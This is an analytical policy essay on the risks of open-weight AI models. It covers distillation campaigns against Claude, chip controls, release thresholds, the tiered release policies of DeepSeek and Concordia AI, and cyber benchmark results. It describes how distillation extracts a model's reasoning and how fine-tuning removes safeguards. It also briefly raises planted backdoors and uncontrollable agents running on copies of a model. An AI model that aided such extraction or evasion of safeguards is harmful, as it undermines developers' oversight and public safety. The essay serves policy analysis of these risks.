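A developer can also learn from a rival that never publishes its weights, by training its own model on the rival model's answers. Developers routinely use this technique, called distillation, to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. American companies object when competitors distil their models without permission.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

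| Developer | Exchanges | What it was trying to copy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies on politically sensitive subjects |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools and computers, coding, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Long coding tasks and use of tools |

DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produced examples for training a model to reason. It also had Claude grade answers against a checklist, so that the grades could serve as rewards in training. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's launch, which came during MiniMax's campaign. The developers bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of ordinary customers.

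Anthropic attributed the campaigns to the three developers using network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence. None of the three developers had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. Moonshot has since said that Kimi K3 improved because of changes to its architecture, not distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek to a US House committee, but OpenAI also competes with DeepSeek.

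Distillation probably mattered much more to some of these developers than to others. Assuming exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, DeepSeek collected about 300 million tokens and MiniMax about 26 billion. At $15 per million tokens, DeepSeek's would have cost about $4,500 and MiniMax's about $390,000. Developers pre-train large models on trillions of tokens, so even MiniMax's collection would have been useful mainly in post-training. DeepSeek's collection looks too small to explain much of its progress, although a small set of well-chosen examples can teach a model a particular skill.

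Better evidence that distillation matters comes from a delay at Z.ai after distillation became harder. In October Anthropic limited users' ability to edit conversation history, a technique for extracting the model's reasoning, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026). Z.ai then missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters. Reuters reported that a person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). This is a single anonymous source, but someone close to a Chinese developer has less reason than Anthropic to exaggerate the importance of distillation.

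Distillation weakens the protection a developer gets from keeping its weights private. If a rival copies some of a hosted model's abilities and publishes the result, anyone can download those abilities without the original filters. The copy is usually incomplete and likely to be weakest where the hosted model refuses to answer. By mid-October, according to Zhou, the US government had not blacklisted any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation. It was relying on companies' technical defences, bans on government purchases and support for American open models.

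### The case that chips matter more than release

Defenders of open weights argue that computing power decides the race and that publishing weights has little effect on it. The November chip rule gives this argument some support. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to Reuters' sources. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas Nvidia chips than other Chinese developers do, some of which also train on Chinese hardware. He called 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Huawei's chips can sustain long training runs.

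Chips seem to matter more for the largest models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, told VOA that limits on distillation affect smaller releases first, because those depend on post-training, while limits on computing power affect the pre-training of flagship models. But a developer that is short of chips also gains the most from a strong published base model, because the weights spare it pre-training that it lacks the computing power to do. The case for chip controls is therefore also a reason not to publish a model well ahead of anything Chinese developers have.

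Just Security warns that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would steer universities, start-ups and governments towards Chinese models. This is a good argument against restricting ordinary American releases, because users would download Kimi or GLM instead. It does not apply to the strongest hosted models, which have no downloadable equivalent.

The defenders' argument that open weights limit concentrated power is harder to answer. If only three or four companies can build frontier models, they can more easily agree to slow down, but they also hold more power over everyone else. Open weights reduce that power but make an agreement harder to keep, since any developer that publishes its weights can undo the others' restraint.

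### If the hosted leaders paused for a year

Suppose the companies with the best hosted models agreed to stop improving them for a year while developers of open-weight models carried on. If open-weight models started four months behind and kept improving at the same pace, they would catch up after four months and be eight months ahead by the end of the year. The most capable models in the world would then be ones that nobody could monitor, patch or withdraw.

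The weak point in this calculation is the steady pace. Let L be the lag in months, T the length of the pause, and s the open developers' pace during the pause as a fraction of their earlier pace. They draw level after L ÷ s months, and at the end of the pause their lead, in months of progress at the old pace, is

s × T − L

A negative result means that they are still behind. The table gives the results for a one-year pause.

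| Pace during the pause | Four-month lag: draws level after | Four-month lag: position after a year | Seven-month lag: position after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 months | 8 months ahead | 5 months ahead |
| Half | 8 months | 2 months ahead | 1 month behind |
| One third | 12 months | Level | 3 months behind |
| One quarter | 16 months | 1 month behind | 4 months behind |

If open developers are four months behind, they would have to slow to less than a third of their earlier pace for the hosted leaders to stay ahead all year. If they are seven months behind, which is closer to the figure for long cyberattacks, slowing to just under 60 percent of that pace would be enough.

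There are good reasons to expect open developers to slow down somewhat during a pause. They learn from hosted models through distillation, and they save effort by pursuing approaches the leaders have already shown to work. A pause would stop the release of new hosted models, but the existing ones would still be available and would be better than the open ones until the gap closed. Open developers might therefore keep their full pace for four months and slow down only after drawing level. If they then moved at a quarter of that pace for the other eight months, they would end the pause two months ahead of the hosted leaders instead of eight.

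To prevent that, the leaders would have to block distillation, or governments restrict chips, when the pause began. If Moonshot's releases came a year apart and each brought the usual improvement, its pace would halve. This would delay the overtaking from the fourth month to the eighth but would not prevent it, unless losing distillation slowed Moonshot further.

Open-weight models could also catch up sooner if the owners of the paused companies' idle processors rented them to others, or if some of those companies' researchers left for companies that were still building models. But the hosted leaders may have stronger models that they have not released, which would make their true lead longer than four months. They could also pause for less time. A two-month pause would use up only half of a four-month lead.

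Nobody has measured s, but the restrictions of late 2026 may allow a first estimate. If Chan is right, tighter limits on distillation should slow smaller releases within months, while the chip rule should mainly delay the flagship models due in 2027. GLM-5.5 is a poor test because both restrictions may have delayed it.

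## How experts, companies and governments have changed their positions

Some of the experts people rely on to judge a release have changed their minds. A change of mind is good evidence if new facts about the risk caused it, but weaker evidence if a competitor's success did. Other experts seem to have changed their minds but are applying the same opinion to stronger models.

### Opinion before 2026

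OpenAI gave one of the first warnings in February 2019, when it announced its language model GPT-2 but released only a small version. It feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading text. It published the full weights that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics still cite the episode. In November 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's former AI chief, accused Amodei, who worked at OpenAI in 2019, of "hyping the dangers" of open models ever since GPT-2, according to NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026). GPT-2 is a fair example of a premature warning, but the model was far too weak to be a guide to the risks of models that can build working exploits.

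Amodei's position has changed little. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that once a developer releases a model in an uncontrolled way, "it's entirely out of your hands." NDTV reports that he also called open-source AI beneficial in most scientific fields and thought the open models of the time carried relatively limited risks. But he worried about where the trend would lead.

That September, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, similarly argued that some models likely to appear soon could be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, and that developers could provide many of the benefits of openness in other ways. In October Mozilla replied with a joint statement, which LeCun signed, calling the idea that only tight proprietary control could prevent large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst". Neither side had much evidence,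 because they were arguing mainly about future models.

In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advised the government not to restrict published weights for the time being, because evidence was lacking. It also recommended monitoring the risks and being ready to act if they grew. Someone who agreed with the NTIA in 2024 could therefore support restrictions now without having changed their mind.

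OpenAI, which had kept its main language models closed since GPT-2, changed course in 2025 for a different reason, competitive pressure. On 31 January, days after the success of DeepSeek's R1 model drove down American technology shares, chief executive Sam Altman wrote on Reddit that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that it was not the highest priority. OpenAI released the gpt-oss weights that August. The company had learned nothing new about safety by January, so Altman's remark is evidence of that pressure. OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss before its release are better evidence about risk, but they covered only that model.

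Safety researchers moved from asking whether developers should publish strong models to asking how to manage the risks when they do. Casper and colleagues give the reasons in their paper. Open-weight models had advanced quickly in 2025 and were an estimated 6 to 12 months behind hosted models, whose developers were reporting that their systems were approaching critical risk thresholds. The 22 authors include Seger, four people from the UK AI Security Institute, two from the Center for AI Safety and one from Hugging Face. Two others, Rishi Bommasani and Kevin Klyman of Stanford, had helped write a 2024 paper that found too little evidence to judge how much risk open models add.

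These researchers accept that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, and they did not conclude that publishing strong models is safe. They agree on 16 technical problems but can still hold very different opinions about any particular release. Seger recently said that preventing concentrated power is the clearest argument for open models. Her 2023 paper recognised the same benefit, so this is not a reversal either.

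### The letter of July 2026

On 24 July 2026 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, used his first post on X to promote Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter had 25 signatories that day, according to Lichtenberg (2026). According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Microsoft shepherded the letter and 235 companies had signed it by 2 August.

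Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the original signatories, and that none of those signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. However, Microsoft, an original signatory, sells other companies' closed models through its cloud service. Google and OpenAI signed within days, as did Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026).

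The letter responded to a political threat. Kimi K3 had come close to the best American models at a much lower price, and the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies accused of distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The signatories did not claim new evidence that open models had become safer.

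They admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argued that closed models can also be breached, misused or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had admitted to that week, was a good example.

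The weakest part of the letter is its request for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", because a developer cannot fix published weights after the harm appears.

### Amodei's reply

Amodei replied on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also opposed a narrower ban that officials were reportedly considering, which would stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

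His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States and use them for military superiority or repression. Such a government could train its models in secret, so this danger is the same whether or not Chinese companies publish weights. His second fear is that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will be badly misaligned. He argued that the proposed ban would not help here either, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

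That is right about misuse, but not about misalignment. A planted backdoor or hidden flaw in a downloaded model would harm the honest company using it. A ban would protect that company, though much would be lost if most Chinese models are sound.

Amodei asked for three other measures: tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Developers would test for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, and weaker models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. He wrote that the tests should determine whether open models are riskier than closed ones, and that new training methods might make open models safer. He did not define "sufficiently capable" or say what should happen to a model that fails.

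Those omissions explain part of the disagreement. If regulators applied the tests to models with their refusals removed and blocked any that failed, they would in effect ban some open-weight models, while an equally capable hosted model might pass because of its filters. Amodei can therefore truthfully say that he opposes banning open-weight models as a category, even though his critics can reasonably expect his proposal to block particular releases.

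David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, objected to the testing requirement itself. Fortune (2026) reported in August that he called it "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and predicted that it would cause long queues and handicap the US against China, "which will not adopt the same constraints". His prediction about China looks doubtful. In October the Chinese government proposed export licences for the weights of the country's most advanced models, and in December DeepSeek published a policy that requires internal approval before it releases the weights of its riskier models, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026). Neither measure is the mandatory testing Amodei wants. He accepts that tests would have to be global to work, so the lack of Chinese participation is still the most serious practical objection to his plan.

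### Brockman's warning

Three weeks later OpenAI also raised an alarm. Its president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *The Defender's Window* that several companies had released open-weight models only a few months behind the most advanced models in cyber skills, and that the next one, due at the end of August, seemed "likely to significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He did not name it, but The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* notes that his post links to GLM-5.3.

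The attack on Hugging Face changed Brockman's view of the danger, and he wrote that it showed OpenAI had "underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities" of its models. He did not contradict the July letter, which OpenAI had also supported, because he did not ask Z.ai to withhold the weights or governments to restrict them. He urged companies to give their security teams AI agents, scan their own systems and work through their backlog of known flaws. As an example, he asked ChatGPT to check his personal website. It found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them within an hour, though he thought many were probably not exploitable on their own.

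In defense of open weights, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested that the alarm might exceed the threat, citing Kimi K3's poor results on ExploitBench. That was weak evidence about GLM-5.3, which scored much higher. The lack of any publicly attributed attack by early October is a better argument, but it counts only against an immediate surge, because Brockman gave no date by which the threat should have grown.

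### The arguments of the autumn

Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3 in late September gave the critics their most detailed evidence so far, and Huang continued to call for more American open models. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) combined the two positions. He accepted that users can often easily remove an open model's safeguards, but argued that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority, or it would cede the field to China. Safer models would help most with accidental harm, since ordinary users might choose them, but someone planning an attack would still choose whichever model was most useful.

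The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, argued that restrictions on open models threatened innovation and liberty more than the models threatened security. Its article supports this mostly by describing the benefits of open models. It does not discuss GLM-5.3's test results, and it wrongly blames the Hugging Face attack on Claude.

In November, the two sides addressed different risks. Guillaume Princen, who runs Anthropic's international business, said open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". Mazin Gilbert, of a Linux Foundation body that supports open AI agents, responded at a conference in Lisbon that every model has vulnerabilities, and that people can fix the ones they can see. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reported both remarks. Gilbert was talking about companies securing their own systems when they use open models.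 Attackers who use those models against other people are a harder problem, and being able to see a model's flaws does not stop them.

### Governments

The US government has changed direction several times, mostly for reasons other than safety evidence. In January 2025 it followed the NTIA's advice and did not restrict published weights in its export rule. In July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, officials considered restricting Chinese open-weight models, and State of AI names Sacks among those who pushed the concern. By early August they had left open-weight models out of the voluntary safety reviews. Rivalry with China seems to explain both of these moves better than any new finding about biological or cyberattack risks, since officials worried about distillation in July and Sacks worried about falling behind in August.

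China's government has a more consistent position than its actions suggest. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi Jinping called for open source in a July speech, but also for security and controllability. Chinese leaders have long insisted on both openness and control, and Webster concluded in August that they had not yet decided how to balance them. The October draft licences moved the balance towards control without abandoning openness.

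### Commercial interests

Most of the loudest voices have money at stake.

| Company | Business | How its position could help the business |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sells hosted access to Claude | Tests, chip controls and limits on distillation would all slow cheaper rivals |
| OpenAI | Sells hosted access, but has also published open weights | Warnings about attackers help to sell its security tools |
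| Nvidia | Sells chips | Thousands of companies running their own models need more chips |
| Microsoft | Sells closed models and hosts open ones | Its cloud service earns money from both |
| Amazon | Rents out computing power and owns a stake in Anthropic | It can profit whichever side wins |

Cheaper open-weight models are already taking business from companies that sell access to hosted models. Revolut, a European online bank, cut its coding costs by 90 percent by moving 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models, Cybernews reports. Anthropic has had more to lose since its shares began trading in November. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, thinks many of the safety concerns are "very genuinely held" but that the leading companies are commercially vulnerable, according to *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest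 problem* in Tom's Hardware.

Nvidia's interest is just as direct, because it profits when more organisations run their own models. Huang had also argued against restricting China's access to American chips. He resigned in November for reasons unrelated to the letter, according to Engadget's *Jensen Huang is out as NVIDIA CEO*. OpenAI's position is less clear. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* repeats a claim, without naming a source, that OpenAI was still lobbying against open weights after it signed the letter.

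Statements that go against a company's interest deserve more weight. Anthropic would have gained from a ban on Chinese models, but Amodei opposed it. Z.ai is known for publishing weights, but it delayed GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking ability. The signatories of the July letter wanted to protect open weights, but they admitted that releases are hard to reverse. For the same reason, Anthropic's claim that hosted models are safer and Nvidia's claim that open models are safer deserve less weight unless independent tests support them.

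### What the two sides now agree on

Supporters and critics of open weights agree that a developer loses control of published weights and that the best open-weight models are only months behind. Hedlin, who wants more open-weight models, cites the same British estimate of four to seven months as the critics. Amodei agrees with the letter that open weights widen access to AI, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses.

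They also largely agree that cyber defence is urgent. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic joined cloud providers, security companies and banks in backing an open letter that warned of a "limited window" to protect hospitals, water plants and other essential services, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*. The July signatories also want defenders to have strong AI models.

They still disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and about what developers should have to show before releasing a model's weights. Amodei wants every model to undergo compulsory tests to settle the first question. The July letter supports "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation" but does not ask governments to require it, so its signatories could accept a test in principle and still oppose any rule letting regulators block a release.

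## Where the line falls as capability rises

Someone can support releasing every open-weight model available today and still expect a future model to be too dangerous to publish. Shakeel Hashim took this position in *The problem with DeepSeek* (Transformer, December 2025). He thought DeepSeek's new v3.2 model was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but he criticised the company for reporting no safety tests. He argued that some model will eventually cross a dangerous threshold, and that its developer has to notice before anyone can download it.

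This "safe now, dangerous later" position is the middle ground of the debate. The NTIA's 2024 advice to monitor published weights without restricting them and Amodei's call for compulsory tests instead of a ban both fit it. But the position gives no guidance unless its supporters can say when releasing weights stops being safe. Eight months after Hashim wrote, Z.ai was holding back GLM-5.3's weights because the model had become so good at exploiting software flaws.

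### Why danger may rise in steps

If danger rose in proportion to test scores, developers could watch it approach. It may instead stay low for a long time and then rise quickly, because many attacks fail unless every stage succeeds. If a model completes each of n steps with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes the whole attack with probability p^n. AISI's simulated company network has 32 steps, which gives these results:

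| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

A model whose success rate per step rises from 80 to 90 percent still nearly always fails at the whole attack, though a test of single steps would show good progress. Rising from 90 to 98 percent is a smaller gain on that test but makes the whole attack about 15 times as likely to succeed. Real steps differ in difficulty, and a real agent can retry failed steps, which makes the higher rate easier to reach. If a model that succeeds 90 percent of the time can retry each failed step once, and its failures are random, its success rate per step becomes 99 percent. Someone could therefore move a published model from the second row of the table to the last by improving the software around it, without changing the weights.

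Cyber test results include jumps of this kind. Kimi K3 achieved code execution on none of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the strongest American models did so on about 20.

The risk may also rise more smoothly, because attackers differ in skill and victims differ in how well they protect themselves. Each improvement in capability therefore makes a few more attacks possible, and across thousands of small firms these separate steps could add up to a nearly steady increase. This is less reassuring in biology, where one successful attack could be catastrophic.

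A developer can also miss a rise in dangerous capability by testing its model only with safeguards in place. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research on the "safety gap", the difference in dangerous capability between a model with and without its safeguards. The gap widens as models get larger, so a developer that tests this way will underestimate the dangerous capability of its largest models most.

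### A line that moves, or that nobody sees in time

Critics of release thresholds complain that the next model is always the one said to be dangerous. Their favourite example is OpenAI's 2019 warning about GPT-2, and a threshold that keeps moving does look like a guess.

But moving the line is sometimes reasonable. Tse and colleagues weigh the risk of a release against society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. On their account, the same model can be too dangerous to release one year and acceptable later, once DNA suppliers screen their orders and companies have patched their software. A developer that raises its line for this reason should be able to point to the defence that improved. A rival's release of a similar model is a much weaker reason, because it leaves society no better protected.

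The opposite worry is that people will find the line only after a model has crossed it. *Beyond the Binary*, a July 2025 paper from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels research organisation, warned that without advance testing "we may only realise we've crossed a dangerous threshold" after release and misuse. Biology already provides some support for this, as Anthropic became unable to rule out that its models could seriously help sophisticated users, and no test showed when this changed.

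Tse and colleagues recommend retesting a model whenever its developer changes the training data, the post-training, the design, the tools it can use or the way it is released. This would catch a jump like the one between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 if the same company made it, but not an outsider's improvements to weights that are already public, so the developer still needs a safety margin.

### The ratchet

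Comparing each release with the best model already public can let risk ratchet upward, because every release raises the baseline for the next one. The table extends the earlier example, in which each release raises the risk by 5 percent, so n releases multiply it by 1.05^n.

| Releases | Increase over the previous model | Increase over the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 28% |
| 10 | 5% | 63% |
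| 15 | 5% | 108% |

A 25 percent cap on the total increase would block the fifth release, while a rule based only on comparison with the previous model would block none.

Developers may not notice a 5 percent increase. CAISI's and Z.ai's ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2 differed by about 14 percent. A developer could honestly report ten times in a row that its new model was no more dangerous than the last, within the margin of error, while the total danger kept rising.

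Defenders of release have two good replies. The first is that refusing to release the tenth model does not undo the other nine releases. Refusal keeps the risk at 1.55 times the starting level instead of 1.63, and the developer that refuses gives up its whole release for that small difference. This is true, but it supports agreeing on a fixed cap early and applying it to every developer. The second is that defences improve too. If better patching and screening cut the risk by 5 percent between releases, ten releases would leave it about 2 percent below where it began. Whether defences keep pace has to be measured, and the slow repairs after Project Glasswing suggest that in software they had not by the middle of 2026.

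### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy that combines a fixed limit with a comparison to existing models. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The company assigns each unreleased model a separate tier in each area (TechNode, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*, 2026), so a model with a mediocre overall ranking can still face the strictest conditions in one area.

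| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Condition for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Analysis against red lines, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Written evidence of a sufficient safety margin below the red lines; otherwise no publication |

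DeepSeek's red lines are outcomes it will not accept. According to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), the company approves hosted access and publication separately, so it could offer an L3 model through its website and API while keeping the weights private.

The policy is a real change for a company that built its reputation on open weights. It also requires tests with the service's filters switched off, under conditions closer to those a downloader would have. But none of the press accounts mentions hostile fine-tuning, so the tests may still fall well short of the worst case.

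The two boundaries between tiers move as other companies release models, so part of the ratchet remains. Suppose a developer's model scored 50 percent on ExploitBench. In early August 2026 it would have been at least in L2, because the best open-weight model, Kimi K3, scored 32 percent. After Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4 percent in Z.ai's own tests, the developer's model would have been in L1 and needed no committee approval, even though it could help an attacker just as much as before.

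Only the red lines can stop this drift, so their firmness matters a great deal. Delo.ua's *DeepSeek обмежить доступ до своїх найпотужніших моделей ШІ через ризик кібератак*, which relies on the Wall Street Journal, reports DeepSeek as saying that the lines rest on expert judgement that it keeps updating, in fields where experts disagree. The company calls the rules precautionary commitments until established regulation exists. That is candid, but it also means that DeepSeek can revise the red lines itself.

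### GLM-5.3 in DeepSeek's tiers

GLM-5.3 is a useful test case because several organisations measured its hacking ability. The classification below is the author's own, based on DeepSeek's policy. DeepSeek has not classified the model, whose weights Z.ai released before the policy existed.

On the broadest evidence, GLM-5.3 belongs in the middle tier for cyberattack. CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model at the time, which rules out L1, and put it about four months behind the American frontier, which rules out L3. Other benchmarks point to different tiers.

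| Test | GLM-5.3 | Hosted comparison | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's combined cyber benchmarks | Best open-weight model | About 4 months ahead | L2 |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | Best open-weight model | 6 to 7 months ahead | L2 |
| Irregular's attack scenarios | 3 of 13 | 9 of 10, on a similar set | L2 |
| ExploitBench | 54.4% | GPT-5.5: 40.7% | L3 |
| ExploitBench | 54.4% | Claude Mythos Preview: 57.2% | L2 or L3, within the usual error |
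| CyberGym | Above Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5 | L3 |

Part of the spread comes from benchmarks measuring different skills. GLM-5.3 was strong at building single exploits and weak at long attacks. A policy that averages the two would hide the strength at building exploits, which an attacker would use.

The choice of hosted model for comparison matters as much. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes the frontier as the level of leading models offered through controlled channels. If that includes models open only to vetted users, such as Mythos Preview and its successor Mythos 5, GLM-5.3 is probably in L2 even on ExploitBench. If it means only models that any customer could use in August, the case for L3 is much stronger.

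A cautious rule would assign a model the highest tier that any sound test supports. This rule would exclude CyberGym, because the best scores were already near the maximum. ExploitBench would still put GLM-5.3 at the border of L3, where DeepSeek's policy would require a developer to write down its safety margin before publishing. Z.ai delayed the release and let security partners test the model, much as L2 would suggest, but published no analysis of the margin.

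Nobody outside the companies could repeat this exercise for biology, because no official biology evaluation of GLM-5.3 or its closest open-weight rivals appears to be public.

### Lines based on expected harm

Tse and colleagues start from harm instead of a model's rank. Five of the eight contributors to their framework of November 2026 work at Concordia AI and three at Z.ai. They sort models into three zones:

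- Green: the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, both for the model as released and for versions that others strip of safeguards or retrain to cause harm. The developer publishes the weights.
- Yellow: the risk is tolerable only with protections from the developer and from the sites that host the model. The developer releases it in stages, limits it to approved users, or offers it through an API while it decides about the weights.
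- Red: the model crosses a red line in a field such as biological weapons or cyberattack. The developer suspends or postpones the release.

The green test is the most demanding part, because it applies to the worst version of the model that someone else might make. Under the framework, an open-weight model therefore crosses a danger threshold at a lower capability than a hosted one, but how much lower is not specified. Developers judge the setting, the possible attackers, the model's capability and society's defences together, without a separate pass mark for each, so two careful developers could put the same model in different zones.

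The framework also omits loss of control from its list of risks that open weights make worse, on the ground that no substantial evidence links the two. DeepSeek's policy covers loss of control. There is a good argument for including it, because a developer cannot switch off agents running on other people's copies of the model, however likely or unlikely such agents are.

In *Beyond the Binary*, the Centre for Future Generations proposes that government AI safety institutes, rather than developers, set risk thresholds and publish testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Most models would stay open. A model above the threshold but valuable to science would either be released only to researchers with verified credentials, the way some medical databases restrict patient data, or run in a closed environment where users cannot obtain the weights. The Centre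 accepts that some future models may be unsafe under any of these arrangements, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

Verified downloads are the weakest part of this plan because a single careless or dishonest recipient can make the weights public, as the LLaMA leak of 2023 showed. A model that would be dangerous if released publicly is therefore much safer in the closed environment.

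Company frameworks vary more. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel call OpenAI's approach to releasing gpt-oss "a moving target" and object that it had no external oversight. The "moving target" criticism fits OpenAI's comparison with other open models, though the company had fixed its High threshold beforehand. The objection about oversight is harder to answer. A framework can also mean little without disclosure. According to *Beyond the Binary*, Meta published the weights of its Llama 4 models in 2025 without a public assessment against its own safety framework, which did not commit it to publishing one.

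### Who decides, who checks and what happens on failure

| Proposal | Who decides | Who checks | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's policy | Its own ethics committee, for L2 and L3 | The company, with outside experts by invitation | No publication of the weights |
| Tse and colleagues | The developer | Outside auditors, especially for models beyond the hosted frontier | Staged or limited access in yellow, suspension in red |
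| Centre for Future Generations | The developer, using shared thresholds | AI safety institutes | Verified researchers only, or no release |

Yicai Global reports that DeepSeek's committee has at least seven members, from teams including security, law and policy as well as product and operations. Staff who want a release will therefore help judge it. The company keeps the written justification for an L3 release internal. Liu doubts that any company will reliably enforce its own safety promises when they conflict with its commercial interests. DeepSeek could ease some of that doubt by publishing each model's tier and a summary of the evidence.

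A developer need not abandon a model that fails. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that DeepSeek could delay an L3 model, publish a different version or limit some of its abilities. A limited model would need its own worst-case test, since others might restore the missing abilities. If a developer moves a model into the red zone after publication, Tse and colleagues propose only responses by hosting sites and other companies, because the weights are already public.

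Letting each company draw its own line also leaves the public dependent on the judgement of the least careful developer, a problem that better committees cannot fix. Suppose ten developers each build a model that is too dangerous to publish, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent.

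Several writers propose a shared test, which would reduce this risk. An article in Just Security calls for the US government and developers to write standards that any open or closed model could pass or fail, but notes that the agency with the authority to issue them cannot make them binding. Some of its criteria, such as loyalty to a foreign government's ideology, concern trust in a model more than the harm a user could do with it. The existing voluntary US review excludes open-weight models, which Tech Policy Press attributes partly to a campaign led by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association.

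The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a voluntary deal in which American laboratories would get legal protection to cooperate on security without breaking competition law. In exchange, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The models would have to be strong enough to beat Chinese ones and safe enough to publish, and the paper acknowledges that the range of capability meeting both conditions may be narrow. That range will shrink if Chinese open-weight models keep improving and the safety limit does not change. The release schedule would then put pressure on the evaluators to raise the limit.

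### The case for having no line

Some defenders of open weights reject thresholds altogether. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argues that the real barriers to weapons of mass destruction are expertise, laboratories, materials and detection, and that a model's text does not remove them. It adds that hosted models can give much of the same help, and that foreign open models will remain available whatever the United States does. On this view, governments should protect those barriers rather than restrict the models.

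The argument about laboratories applies better to novices than to trained scientists, and it has little bearing on hacking. The comparison with hosted models holds only to the extent that those models' filters fail.

The argument about foreign models is the hardest to dismiss, but it applies only to models no more capable than those people can already download. It also assumes that foreign developers will publish whatever they build, and DeepSeek has now written down the conditions under which it would not publish a model.
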